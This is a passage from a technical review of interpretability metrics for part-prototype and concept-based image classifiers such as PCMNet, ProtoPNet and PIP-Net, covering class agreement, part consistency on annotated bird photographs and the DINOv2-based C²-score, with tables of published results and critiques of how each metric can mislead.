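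| Network | Cars, within classes | Cars, between classes | Birds, within classes | Birds, between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.45 ± 2.7 | 27.26 ± 28.10 | 57.38 ± 3.50 | 25.45 ± 23.82 |
| ProtoPNet | 45.70 ± 4.9 | 11.22 ± 5.5 | 51.47 ± 5.8 | 10.16 ± 9.2 |
| PIP-Net (ConvNeXt) | 52.78 ± 7.4 | 9.07 ± 9.4 | 54.80 ± 8.3 | 7.77 ± 8.0 |
| PIP-Net (ResNet-50) | 42.40 ± 17.5 | 17.4 ± 2.4 | 42.28 ± 3.2 | 15.57 ± 15.7 |
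| PCMNet | 55.32 ± 6.1 | 1.88 ± 9.37 | 58.55 ± 7.5 | 1.22 ± 10.1 |

The ranking depends on how the two scores are combined. The next table adds a faithfulness score for the cars, which measures how much the model's performance drops when its five most important concepts are removed.

| Network | Cars, difference | Cars, ratio | Birds, difference | Birds, ratio | Cars, drop after removing five concepts |
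|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.2 | 3.1 | 31.9 | 2.3 | 6.61 |
| ProtoPNet | 34.5 | 4.1 | 41.3 | 5.1 | 80.12 |
| PIP-Net (ConvNeXt) | 43.7 | 5.8 | 47.0 | 7.1 | 95.66 |
| PIP-Net (ResNet-50) | 25.0 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 2.7 | 93.15 |
| PCMNet | 53.4 | 29.4 | 57.3 | 48.0 | 91.73 |

By difference, the ordinary network comes first on cars and fourth on birds. By ratio, PCMNet leads by a wide margin on both. (Alehdaghi and colleagues describe the drop as a loss of confidence in one place and of accuracy in another. It cannot be in percentage points of accuracy, because PIP-Net's 95.66 is higher than its accuracy of 88.5%.)

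On cars, removing the ordinary network's five most important features, out of 2,048, causes a drop of only 6.61. The drop is 0.23 if the five are chosen by activation alone, ignoring their weights in the final layer. A list of the network's top features would therefore explain very little about its decisions, yet images of the same car model have very similar feature vectors. Results on neural collapse suggest that training a network to separate classes is enough to produce this similarity.

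Its high agreement between classes may partly come from features that are somewhat active in every image. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) measures this effect by testing whether a metric can match each unit of a concept bottleneck model to its correct bird attribute. Adding 1 to all activations reduced cosine similarity's score from about 0.9 or more to below 0.05, while the other metrics' scores did not change. The paper's text and table give different exact figures. The paper recommends Pearson correlation, which subtracts the mean before calculating the cosine. For the sparrow photographs from the beginning, the correlation is 0.97 within the species and −0.98 between the species, with or without 1 added to every activation.

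It is also unclear why ProtoPNet's published score is as low as 10.16%. In the earlier example, two bird species had a cosine of 0.60 with a background activation of 0.3. A score of 10.16% would require a background of about 0.075. Either ProtoPNet's prototypes for other species were almost inactive or the activations were rescaled, although the paper's description of the metric does not mention rescaling.

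The underlying network matters for PIP-Net. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt raises the difference on cars by 18.7 points, twice the gap between PIP-Net with ConvNeXt and ProtoPNet, but barely changes the faithfulness score. PCMNet uses ResNet-50, so the fairest comparison is with the ResNet-50 version of PIP-Net. PCMNet beats that version on both agreement scores on both datasets.

A model whose concepts only copied its predicted label would do better than all of these models, so choosing a model by these scores would favor one whose concepts mean nothing. With PCMNet's accuracy, and with errors scattered over many classes, its within-class score would be about 79 on cars and 72 on birds, compared with PCMNet's 55.32 and 58.55, and its between-class score would be close to 0.

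### How reliable PCMNet's lead is

PCMNet's ratio of 29 on cars is sensitive to small changes because its denominator, the inter-class agreement, is only 1.88. The ratio would be 19 if that agreement were one point higher and 63 if it were one point lower. The published deviation of the agreement is 9.37, five times the average. If the agreement were one deviation above the average, the ratio would be 4.9, lower than the 5.8 of PIP-Net with ConvNeXt. If it were one deviation below, the ratio would be negative.

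How much this matters depends on what the deviation measures, which the table does not specify. If it is the spread between training runs, the ratio is close to meaningless. If it is the spread between pairs of images, the average could still be precise, because there are millions of pairs. The published figures would fit a case where 4% of pairs have a cosine of 0.49 and the rest have a cosine of 0. Each car model would then share much of its explanation with seven or eight others, but the average of 1.88 would not show this.

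Negative activations could also produce a low average, because positive and negative similarities between classes could cancel out. Alehdaghi and colleagues write that PCMNet's activations cannot be negative, but they define them with a cosine, which can be negative.

Some of the published numbers look doubtful. PIP-Net with ResNet-50 has a between-class deviation of 2.4 on cars and 15.7 on birds, although the averages are similar. PCMNet's accuracy on cars is 88.7% in the main comparison and 87.5% in later tables, although the faithfulness scores are identical. PCMNet's inter-class agreement is low enough that small errors would not change the finding, but such errors could account for gaps of two or three points, such as the one between PCMNet and PIP-Net within classes.

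### The origin of PCMNet's metrics

Alehdaghi and colleagues credit their metrics to *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, which treats agreement very differently. It introduces PCX, a method for checking the decisions of trained networks. PCX calculates how much each concept contributed to the prediction for each image, then finds typical combinations of contributions within each class. The paper calls these combinations "prototypes", although they describe whole decisions rather than parts of an image.

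A class can have several typical combinations of concepts. For example, flamingos photographed from different distances or angles can produce different combinations. PCX therefore allows images of the same class to have different explanations.

PCX does not treat high similarity between classes as a fault either. The paper compares the typical concept combinations of 20 ImageNet classes by cosine similarity and finds groups of similar fish and similar birds. The brambling and the robin have a similarity of 80%. Both classes rely on orange-brown areas, but a grey-white spotted texture points to the brambling. PCMNet's inter-class score would count this similarity against the model, even though the comparison shows users what the two birds have in common.

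In another example, the most characteristic concept for ImageNet's "carton" class was a Chinese watermark that covers the whole image. If most carton photographs activate a watermark concept and few others do, it improves both agreement scores, even though the watermark is not a feature of cartons.

Coverage is the closest measure in the paper to a class-agreement score. It measures how often PCX can use an unseen image's concept vector to assign the image to the right one of eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With contributions calculated by layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces the output back through the network, coverage was between 56% and 71% for three types of network. With each concept's maximum activation, it was 28% to 40%. The choice between activations and contributions can therefore change how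 well concept vectors separate the classes. PCMNet's results table has rows for both, but the agreement scores are the same in each pair of rows, so Alehdaghi and colleagues apparently calculated them only once.

### Distances between prototypes

Other researchers use "intra-class" and "inter-class" for comparisons between prototypes. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, tested ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, a model related to ProtoPNet in which classes share a pool of prototypes. Their software library, QuanProto, calculates 22 metrics. For most of them, it considers only the five most active prototypes in each image, because users would see only a few.

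QuanProto's intra-class distance is 1 minus the cosine between two prototypes of the same class, averaged over all pairs. Its inter-class distance is the same average for prototypes of different classes. Both should be large. For example, a sparrow's head and wing prototypes should differ because they represent different parts. PCMNet's metric instead compares photographs, and two photographs of that sparrow should activate both prototypes to a similar degree. A high cosine within a class is therefore a good result in PCMNet's table but a bad one in QuanProto's.

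PIP-Net has no separate prototype vectors, so Schlinge and colleagues also measured distances between the image features that best match the prototypes. The table lists these feature distances, which equal the prototype distances for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool on both datasets. It also lists an entropy score, for which lower is better.

| Network | Birds, same class | Birds, different classes | Birds, entropy | Cars, same class | Cars, different classes | Cars, entropy |
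|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| ProtoPool | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| PIP-Net | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.35 |

Schlinge and colleagues conclude that ProtoPNet and ProtoPool failed to learn clearly different prototypes. The distances alone are weak evidence for this because they measure angle, while both networks compare prototypes with image regions by squared distance. Vectors far from the origin can point in almost the same direction and still be far enough apart for the network to distinguish them. ProtoPNet identified 82.6% of the cars correctly with prototypes whose distances round to 0.00 within classes and 0.02 between classes.

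On bird images, the places where ProtoPNet's five most active prototypes match best are on average about two cells apart on the 7 by 7 grid. The average is 0.7 cells for ProtoPool and four for PIP-Net. An explanation from ProtoPNet or ProtoPool may therefore list five prototypes that all respond to nearly the same spot.

PIP-Net's distances are close to 1 largely because of its design. Regions that belong to different prototypes have features with almost no overlap, whatever the prototypes show. The distance between classes is probably slightly smaller because classes can share a prototype.

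Schlinge and colleagues nevertheless consider PIP-Net the most interpretable of the three, partly because it uses few prototypes per decision and changes little under image noise. But when they looked at the images, they found that people could often guess what a prototype meant from one image, only for the closest matching training image to seem to show something else. All three networks had this problem, and all three also scored low on QuanProto's measure based on annotated bird parts.

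### What QuanProto's entropy measures

To calculate the entropy, QuanProto takes one prototype's similarity scores on all test images, divides them by the highest score and sorts them into ten bins. If h is the share of images in a bin, the entropy is the sum of −h log h over the bins. Schlinge and colleagues read a low value as a sign that only features of the intended class are close to the prototype.

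But the calculation does not use class labels. A prototype that scores near 1 on all photographs of one bird species and near 0 on the rest has an entropy of about 0.03 with natural logarithms. It would have the same entropy if its high scores fell on the same number of randomly chosen photographs. A prototype with the same score on every image would have an entropy of 0, the best possible value, because all its scores fall into one bin. The concept-label entropy that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use would give such a prototype the worst possible value.

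PIP-Net's low entropy surprised Schlinge and colleagues, who had expected shared prototypes to vary more from image to image. The entropy may be low because the formula gives a low value to a prototype that is absent from most images, even if the images that contain it come from many classes.

*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) uses QuanProto's two distances to evaluate a network that divides each image into segments, crops the image to a box around each segment and processes each crop separately. A prototype therefore can't respond to anything outside its crop. The training objective includes a term that pushes prototypes of the same class apart, so a large intra-class distance would show that the training worked, but not that the prototypes stand for recognisable parts.

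In preparatory work, they tuned two segmentation methods to cut photographs of the same bird species into the same parts, but segments with the same meaning recurred in only 8.95% of cases with one method and 7.48% with the other. With such segments, a network may have different parts to match in two photographs of one species, which can lower intra-class agreement for reasons unrelated to the prototypes.

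### Agreement among fox images and in medical scans

*MACE* (Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues, 2020) includes an early check of this kind. MACE attaches a module to a trained network and learns ten concepts for each class. For every image, it represents each concept as a list of 32 numbers. Kumar and colleagues calculated the distances between the 50 lists for ten fox images and five randomly chosen fox concepts. Lists for the same concept in different images were closer together than lists for different concepts.

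The check covers a single class, so it does not measure agreement between classes. MACE's training objective also directly rewards the pattern that Kumar and colleagues found, by pulling descriptions of the same concept together and pushing different concepts apart. Some concepts described the background instead of the animal, and one of these contributed strongly to the prediction for most of the images that Kumar and colleagues displayed.

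*Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) uses a score called activation consistency for medical images. The method changes the last layers of an ordinary classifier to produce a map of positive and negative evidence for each class, then averages each map to get the class score. Activation consistency is the share of positive values in the maps of diseased patients and the share of negative values in the maps of healthy ones, and both should be high. Since the same maps determine the prediction, an accurate model will tend to do well.

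A high share of positive values can be a poor goal when the disease affects only a small area. Djoumessi and Berens tested this kind of model on cross-sectional scans of the retina, some of which showed drusen, small deposits under the retina. With a VGG-16 network, adding a penalty that favours sparse maps reduced the share of positive values in diseased scans from 0.75 to 0.35. The share of negative values in healthy scans rose from 0.51 to 0.95. (The published figures for chest X-rays are the same, which may be a copying error.)

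Clinicians had marked the drusen in 40 scans, so Djoumessi and Berens could also check whether the maps highlighted the right places. Of the 15 image patches with the strongest evidence, the share that overlapped a marked area rose from 0.72 to 0.82. The maps became better at locating the disease, even though activation consistency for diseased patients had fallen by more than half.

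## Tests against annotated object parts

Class agreement does not measure whether a "wing bars" concept matched a wing or a twig. Huang and colleagues designed their consistency score to check this, using the 15 body parts that people marked in the bird photographs. They also call it the part-consistency score, which distinguishes it from class agreement.

### Calculating the part consistency score

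The calculation takes one prototype at a time and uses only the test photographs of that prototype's own class, about 29 per bird species.

1. Enlarge the prototype's similarity map to the size of the photograph and find its highest point.
2. Draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around that point.
3. Note which annotated parts lie inside the box. Each of the 15 parts gets a 1 or a 0.
4. For each part, average these values over the photographs that show the part.
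5. Count the prototype as consistent if the highest of the 15 averages is at least 0.8.

The network's score is the percentage of its prototypes that pass.

Suppose a species has 30 test photographs, and 25 of them show the throat. If a prototype's box contains the throat in 21 of those 25, its average for the throat is 21/25, or 0.84. If the box contains the left wing in 12 of the 16 photographs that show it, its average for the left wing is 0.75. If all other parts have lower averages, the prototype's highest average is 0.84, and it passes. If half of the network's prototypes pass, the network's part consistency is 50.

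The prototype in this example passes only because step 4 leaves out photographs that do not show the part. Huang and colleagues describe this correction in their supplement, but the formula in the main paper divides by all photographs. Under that formula, the prototype would score 21/30, or 0.70, and fail.

The correction is reasonable, since a prototype cannot mark a throat that is out of sight, but it can also hide the fact that a prototype marks two different things. If a prototype marks the left eye whenever that eye is visible and the tail in every other photograph, its average for the left eye is 1, the best possible value. The prototype for both suns and dogs in the toy example by Nauta and colleagues would also pass if people had annotated suns and dogs and each happy picture contained only one of them.

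Part consistency depends on where a prototype matches best and not on how strongly, because every similarity map has a highest point, even if the prototype barely matches anything in the photograph. Class agreement depends on the strength of the match, regardless of its location. Part consistency also doesn't compare classes, so the result for a chipping sparrow's wing prototype stays the same even if it also matches the wings of 20 other species.

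Using only one class is difficult when a network's classes share prototypes, so Huang and colleagues changed the rule for two such networks. For ProtoTree, which arranges shared prototypes in a decision tree, they used the 30 photographs that activated each prototype most strongly, to match the usual number per species. These photographs may come from several species, but they are the prototype's best matches. For ProtoPool, they used only photographs of the species to which the network assigns the prototype most strongly. A ProtoPool prototype could therefore mark the wing in its main species and the tail in another, and still pass.

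### Results from 2023

Huang and colleagues tested five published models and one of their own on the bird photographs, building each model on five underlying networks in turn. The table gives each model's lowest and highest results. Deformable ProtoPNet builds each prototype from several pieces that can move relative to one another, and TesNet gives each class its own region of the feature space.

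| Network | Part consistency | Stability | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 | 77.9–83.3 |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5 |

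With every underlying network, more than two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed. Until then, researchers had mostly supported their claims of interpretability with a few example images, which Huang and colleagues concluded are unreliable. ProtoPNet also scored low on PartImageNet, a dataset that goes beyond birds, with 158 classes and 41 kinds of annotated parts. There, Huang and colleagues measured a part consistency of 10.6 to 27.3 for ProtoPNet and 34.5 to 55.3 for their own network. They report only accuracy for Stanford Cars, so their results can't be used to check the low between-class agreement of PCMNet's car concepts.

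The stability score in the table is the share of photographs in which a prototype's box still contains exactly the same parts after Huang and colleagues add random noise, averaged over all prototypes. Even a small shift counts as a failure if it brings one more part into the box. The score is lenient toward prototypes that match the background far from the bird, which count as stable because their boxes contain no parts before or after the noise is added.

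Stricter versions of the stability test lower the scores. With ResNet-34 as the underlying network, ProtoPNet's stability was 53.8. It fell to 35.1 when the area shared by the two boxes had to be at least 80% of their combined area, and to 26.2 when Huang and colleagues used noise designed to disrupt the similarity map. Their own network scored 72.1, 70.4 and 60.8 on the same three tests, and came first each time.

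### Part consistency and accuracy

Huang and colleagues report that among models with the same underlying network, more accurate ones generally have higher part consistency scores. ProtoPNet is also more accurate on species for which more of its prototypes pass, and its score increases during training. Their explanation is that a model makes mistakes if it compares the head in a test image with the stomach in a training image.

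This is plausible, but the correlations have other possible causes. A species that people nearly always photograph from the side may be easier to recognise, and its parts may also be easier to find. Training improves many things at once, so two measures can rise together even if neither affects the other.

Higher accuracy did not always come with higher part consistency in the benchmark. ProtoPNet had its two highest part consistency scores, 31.6 and 28.3, with the two underlying networks that made it least accurate (78.0% with both). When its underlying network was first trained on a large collection of nature photographs, ProtoTree reached 82.2% accuracy, about nine points above its best result in the table, but its part consistency was still only 16.4.

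Another exception comes from a training term that Huang and colleagues added to their network. Early layers of an image network preserve the layout of the photograph better than late ones, so the term penalises the last layer when its pattern of similarities between locations differs from that of an early layer. On ResNet-34, giving this term more weight raised part consistency from 70.6 to 71.8 and lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 83.6%, according to their supplement. These changes are small, but consistency also rose and accuracy fell with two other underlying networks, so accuracy can't be used as a substitute for part consistency.

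### Better part matching with more similar prototypes

Part consistency can also improve while the prototypes of different species become more alike. This happened in an experiment on score aggregation, Huang and colleagues' other main change to ProtoPNet.

Score aggregation removes the negative weights that penalize a match between a chipping sparrow's wing prototype and a field sparrow's wing. Each class score becomes a weighted average of the activations of that class's own prototypes, with positive weights that add up to 1.

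For each prototype, Huang and colleagues also counted the prototypes of other species whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.6. The table shows the results with and without score aggregation.

| Underlying network | Part consistency | Similar prototypes in other species | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 52.9 → 67.5 | 3.9 → 8.5 | 82.3 → 83.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 50.7 → 59.2 | 4.7 → 9.8 | 83.8 → 84.3 |
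| VGG-19 | 44.6 → 50.4 | 7.3 → 10.8 | 80.6 → 82.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 52.9 → 65.3 | 6.2 → 11.8 | 83.4 → 84.8 |

All three numbers rose with every underlying network. Once the prototypes no longer had to distinguish similar wings, more of them corresponded to a single body part, and more had counterparts in other species. Classification accuracy did not fall, because the classifier could still combine several prototypes to identify a species.

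The additional similar prototypes probably worsen the score on a metric that counts low inter-class agreement as good. A photograph that activates one wing prototype will tend to activate its counterparts too, so photographs of different species will have more active concepts in common. The effect on the average may be small, since even 8.5 similar prototypes are under half a percent of the 1,990 that belong to other species. Huang and colleagues compared prototypes rather than the concept vectors of photographs, so we don't know how much inter-class agreement changed. Still, the experiment supports the earlier argument, based on the two sparrows, that pushing classes apart can make individual concepts worse.

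### OPAL and LucidPPN

The difference between class separation and part matching is easier to see in a newer network, *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), which gives each species five prototypes of its own, 1,000 in total. As in PIP-Net, the prototypes compete for each location in the feature map, and a prototype's activation is its highest value on the map. The network scales the concept vector to a length of 1 and predicts the species whose fixed target is nearest to it. Each target has five equal entries for the species' own prototypes and zeros everywhere else.

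These targets are a form of label copying, so if OPAL always reached them, it would have perfect class agreement regardless of what its prototypes matched. Training pushes the network towards this agreement, but its part consistency on the birds is only 50.5, so about half of its prototypes fail the test.

Carretero and colleagues also trained a version that removed the competition between prototypes and used average values instead of the highest ones. It had the same targets and nearly the same accuracy, 85.0% compared with 85.6%. But its part consistency was lower, at 40.3 compared with 50.5, as was its stability, at 65.1 compared with 75.9. They did not measure class agreement, so it is unknown whether that changed too. The experiment shows that two networks with the same class targets and almost equal accuracy can differ by ten points in how well their prototypes follow body parts.

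The next table compares OPAL with six other networks. ProtoPShare is a version of ProtoPNet that merges similar prototypes after training, and LucidPPN processes colour separately from shape.

| Network | Part consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
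| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |

OPAL comes second in both columns, but the comparison leaves out the network by Huang and colleagues, which had a part consistency of at least 56.5 on the main benchmark with every underlying network they tried. OPAL leads PIP-Net by less than a point. The figures for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool are the 2023 results for ResNet-152, while OPAL uses the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each design.

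LucidPPN has by far the highest part consistency here, although its accuracy on birds is 81.5%, about four points below OPAL's. Carretero and colleagues suggest that the high consistency may be partly due to its training. A separate network, PDiscoNet, divides the training images into parts, and LucidPPN learns to align its prototypes with them. A high score is therefore less surprising than it would be for a network that had to discover the parts itself. Users still benefit if the prototypes really do follow body parts, but the score then measures how well the training worked and is little evidence of whether part-prototype networks learn recognisable parts on their own.

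### The threshold and the soft score

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, call the threshold of 0.8 and the size of the box arbitrary. They still use the score to evaluate their own network, PixPNet, because it allows comparisons between models.

A fixed threshold can turn small differences into large ones. If every prototype of one network has a highest average of 0.79 and every prototype of another has 0.81, the networks score 0 and 100. The threshold can also reverse a ranking. If half of a third network's prototypes have a highest average of 0.82 and the other half 0.20, that network scores 50 and ranks above the first, although its mean is 0.51 and the first network's is 0.79.

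Chance also affects the results because there are so few test photographs per species. Suppose that a part is visible in all 29 photographs of a species and that the photographs are independent. A prototype that would land on the part 75% of the time in the long run has a 23% chance of passing, and one that would land on it 85% of the time has a 26% chance of failing. Many of these errors cancel out over 2,000 prototypes, but the result for a single prototype near the threshold is unreliable.

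Carmichael and colleagues propose a soft score, which drops the threshold and averages over all prototypes. The prototype in the throat example would contribute 0.84 instead of a pass. Most of the soft scores they calculated were between 0.6 and 0.8, just below the usual threshold. Large gaps between published scores may therefore correspond to modest differences in how often prototypes land on the same part. The soft score doesn't resolve the double meaning, because it starts from the same 15 averages.

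### The box and the location of a match

The box covers about a tenth of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. Huang and colleagues cropped the photographs to the bird, so the box can cover a sizeable part of the animal. A bird's crown, forehead, eyes, beak and throat are close together and will often fall into one box. A prototype could match the crown in some photographs and the throat in others, and still pass because the eye was in the box each time.

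Huang and colleagues' best examples are of this coarse kind. In one, a prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo has a highest average of 0.97, and they describe it as marking the head, which is not one of the 15 annotated parts. That average is good evidence that the prototype stays in one area, but it would not justify a name as specific as "striped crown". A smaller box would be more precise but would miss more parts when the similarity map is only slightly off.

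How researchers place the box also matters. The usual method enlarges the similarity map and assumes that a cell in its top left corner describes the top left corner of the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues object that each cell can depend on a much larger area. In most of the networks tested in earlier papers, every cell depends on the entire photograph. PixPNet limits this area and places the box by first calculating exactly which pixels can influence each cell.

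They compared the two methods on ten versions of PixPNet, keeping the box size, prototypes and predictions the same. The new method gave a higher part consistency score for eight versions, the same score for one and a lower score for one (47.9 instead of 53.5). A version based on VGG-16 scored 69.5 with the new method and 44.1 with the usual one. Some of the failures in the 2023 benchmark may therefore come from how the box was placed. But if every cell in a network depends on the whole photograph, there is no small region that the box could correctly mark.

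PixPNet's scores are not directly comparable with that benchmark, even though Carmichael and colleagues put them in the same table. They did not crop the photographs, and they counted left and right parts as the same part. Suppose both wings are always visible, and a prototype lands on the left wing in half of the photographs and on the right wing in the other half. It averages 0.5 for each wing and fails under the original rule, but if both count as "wing", it averages 1 and passes. Merging left and right is sensible, since most people would give both wings the same name and training often includes mirrored images, but it also makes the test easier.

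The explanation a user gets consists of the place where a prototype matches and the picture that represents the prototype. Carmichael and colleagues point out that the network by Huang and colleagues, unlike ProtoPNet, does not replace its prototypes with real image regions. Its prototypes can reliably match the same body part without corresponding exactly to any image region a user could look at.

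### Concepts without annotations

All 15 annotations are of bird parts, but some prototypes represent oceans, tree branches or the hands of people holding birds. Carmichael and colleagues note that the score can misjudge these prototypes. A prototype that always matches open water fails because its box contains no annotated part, even though a person could easily name what it matches. One that always matches the branch under the bird may pass as a "leg" prototype because the bird's feet are in the box. Annotating the background would help, but it would require relabeling thousands of photographs. The C²-score avoids the need for annotations by using a separate vision model.

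The part consistency score also evaluates each prototype separately, so five prototypes that all mark the head can score as high as five that mark different parts. Carretero and colleagues measure this overlap with a separate score, which is 0% if a species' prototypes all peak in different cells of the feature map and 100% if they all peak in the same cell. On the birds, the overlap score was 1.7% for OPAL and 77.3% for an otherwise identical version without competition between prototypes. With five prototypes per species, these scores correspond to averages of about 4.9 and 1.9 different cells.

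Purity, as Nauta and colleagues use the term for PIP-Net, is closer to what most people would want from a concept. A pure prototype covers only one visual element, so a prototype that marks eyes in some photographs and tails in others is not pure. A pure prototype can belong to several classes, such as a wing prototype shared by 20 species. Nauta and colleagues also checked their prototypes against annotated bird parts, so purity, too, fails to account for backgrounds. Even a perfectly pure prototype may show something that people cannot recognise, and testing this requires studies with human judges.

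### QuanProto's version and ProtoMask

The QuanProto library contains another measure called "consistency". Schlinge and colleagues took the idea from Huang and colleagues but apply it only to the five most active prototypes in each image. QuanProto also locates these prototypes by tracing each similarity score back through the network to the pixels, instead of enlarging the similarity map. Its results therefore aren't directly comparable with the part consistency scores above.

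Meinert and colleagues used this version to evaluate ProtoMask, their segment-based network. All networks in their comparison were based on ResNet-50.

| Network | QuanProto consistency (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoMask, first segmentation method | 6.08 | 73.03 |
| ProtoMask, second segmentation method | 6.02 | 60.08 |
| ProtoPool | 31.26 | 67.74 |
| ProtoPNet | 47.08 | 68.62 |
| PIP-Net | 48.32 | 74.38 |
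| ProtoPNet, uncropped photographs | 63.94 | 63.47 |

ProtoPNet's score of 47.08 is well above the 15.1 to 31.6 reported in the 2023 benchmark. The measure and the training both differ, so the higher score does not mean that ProtoPNet has improved.

ProtoPNet with uncropped photographs has the highest score in the table, but it was less accurate than the cropped version and highlighted more background, with an overlap of 56% instead of 26%. A bird takes up less of an uncropped photograph, so a highlighted region of the same size covers more of its body. ProtoPNet's highlighted regions covered 22% of the bird, up from 10% with cropped photographs. This may have brought more annotated parts into each region and raised the score without making the prototypes more specific.

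But large regions do not guarantee a high score. ProtoMask's regions covered about 43% of the bird, and its consistency was only about 6% with both segmentation methods. Meinert and colleagues attribute the low score to inconsistent segments. They suggest that a prototype then learns to match several kinds of segment because this helps the network classify images. With the better segmentation method, ProtoMask was more accurate than ProtoPNet on cropped photographs, although its consistency score was only about an eighth as high.

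## Tests against a separate vision model, with a random baseline

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use a second vision model instead of part annotations. Their C²-score measures whether the regions that a concept marks in different images have similar features in DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled photographs. A meaningless concept scored 0.0005 across images of all classes, but 0.40 on average among images of the same class.

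### Calculating the C²-score

DINOv2 divides an image into patches and outputs a feature vector, a list of numbers, for each patch. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use another network, LoftUp, to upsample these vectors so that every pixel p has its own, f(p). They then subtract the dataset's average feature vector, a step called centring.

The concept under test supplies a strength s(I) for each image I, and an attribution map a(p) that shows where in the image it matched. The strengths are the concept's activations, rescaled to add up to 1 over all images. The map gives each pixel's share of the activation, and these shares also add up to 1. Averaging the pixel features with the map as weights gives one vector for the marked region:

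e(I) = Σ a(p) f(p), over all pixels p.

The concept's consistency is the average cosine between these vectors, with more weight on images where the concept is strong:

consistency = Σ s(I) s(J) cos(e(I), e(J)), over all pairs of different images I and J.

The C²-score of a set of concepts is their mean consistency minus the consistency of a random concept.

Suppose feature vectors have only two numbers. Helmet pixels have the vector (1, 0) in every photograph, the street behind a cyclist has (0, 1) and the grass behind an American football player has (0, −1). A concept that puts 80% of its map on the helmet and 20% on the background has the vectors (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, −0.2) in the two photographs, and the cosine between them is 0.88. If the concept split its map equally between helmet and background, the cosine would be 0.

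Unlike class agreement, the C²-score therefore drops if a "wing bars" concept marks a wing in one photograph and a twig in the next. But the calculation doesn't use the concept's name, so a "wing bars" concept that always marked the bird's crown could still score well.

The formula slightly penalises rare concepts. It leaves out pairs of an image with itself, so the remaining weights add up to less than 1. A perfect concept scores 0.9 if it is equally strong in ten images and 0.8 if it is equally strong in five, the fewest that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues accept.

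### What a random concept scores

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues made the random concept by drawing a random map for every image and applying a random threshold to it. The concept's consistency was 0.0005 across the whole ImageNet test set, averaged over three runs. Within single classes, it averaged 0.4008, with a standard deviation of 0.1166 across the 1,000 classes.

The value is near zero mostly because of centring, as with the means of the 200 bird species. About one pair of images in a thousand comes from the same class, and these pairs account for roughly 0.0004 of the 0.0005.

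The within-class value is more informative. Photographs of flamingos tend to show pink birds standing in water. If a random map spreads its weight over both, its vector is close to the average of the whole image, which is similar across flamingo photographs. Each DINOv2 patch feature also contains information from the rest of the image, so a patch of water beside a flamingo can have different features from one beside a ship. Both effects make the vectors of same-class images similar, regardless of where the concept matched.

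An agreement score within classes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a meaningless concept would score on the same images. Alehdaghi and colleagues give no such baseline for PCMNet's 55.32 on cars. Subtracting 40 from that score would be wrong, because their concept vectors contain activations, not DINOv2 features. Repeating the calculation with random vectors in place of PCMNet's cluster centres would give a suitable baseline. It could be high, since even the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 83.45 on the same cars. The part consistency score also compares images within a class, and its baseline could be the score for a box at the same point in every cropped photograph.

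A single baseline for all classes would still be too crude, because random consistency varies by class. Within one standard deviation of the average, it ranges from 0.28 to 0.52. A consistency of 0.50 would be below random for a class with very uniform images but well above random for a varied class.

### How subtraction changes the ranking

In this made-up example, two concepts fire for a single class and a third fires for many. The last column is the improvement over random divided by the largest possible improvement, which is 1 minus the random score.

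| Concept | Classes | Consistency | Random concept | Difference | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra stripes | One | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Flamingo legs | One | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Helmet | Many | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Subtracting the random baseline moves the helmet concept from last place to first, because much of the other two concepts' consistency comes from images of the same class looking alike.

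But subtraction also limits how high a class-specific concept can score. A perfect one gets 0.60, while a perfect shared concept gets almost 1. The division in the last column puts zebra stripes first again, although flamingo legs stay behind the helmet. The C²-score only subtracts, so it favours shared concepts when both kinds are very consistent.

### FaCT compared with earlier methods

FaCT gets its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's features as a combination of a few concepts from a long list. For the last block of a ResNet-50, the list has 16,384 concepts, of which at most 16 are active at each location. These concepts averaged a C²-score of 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the layer's original channels. In a late layer of a DenseNet-121, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.39. On the bird photographs, it rose from 0.32 to 0.58 in the last block of a ResNet-34,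 and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

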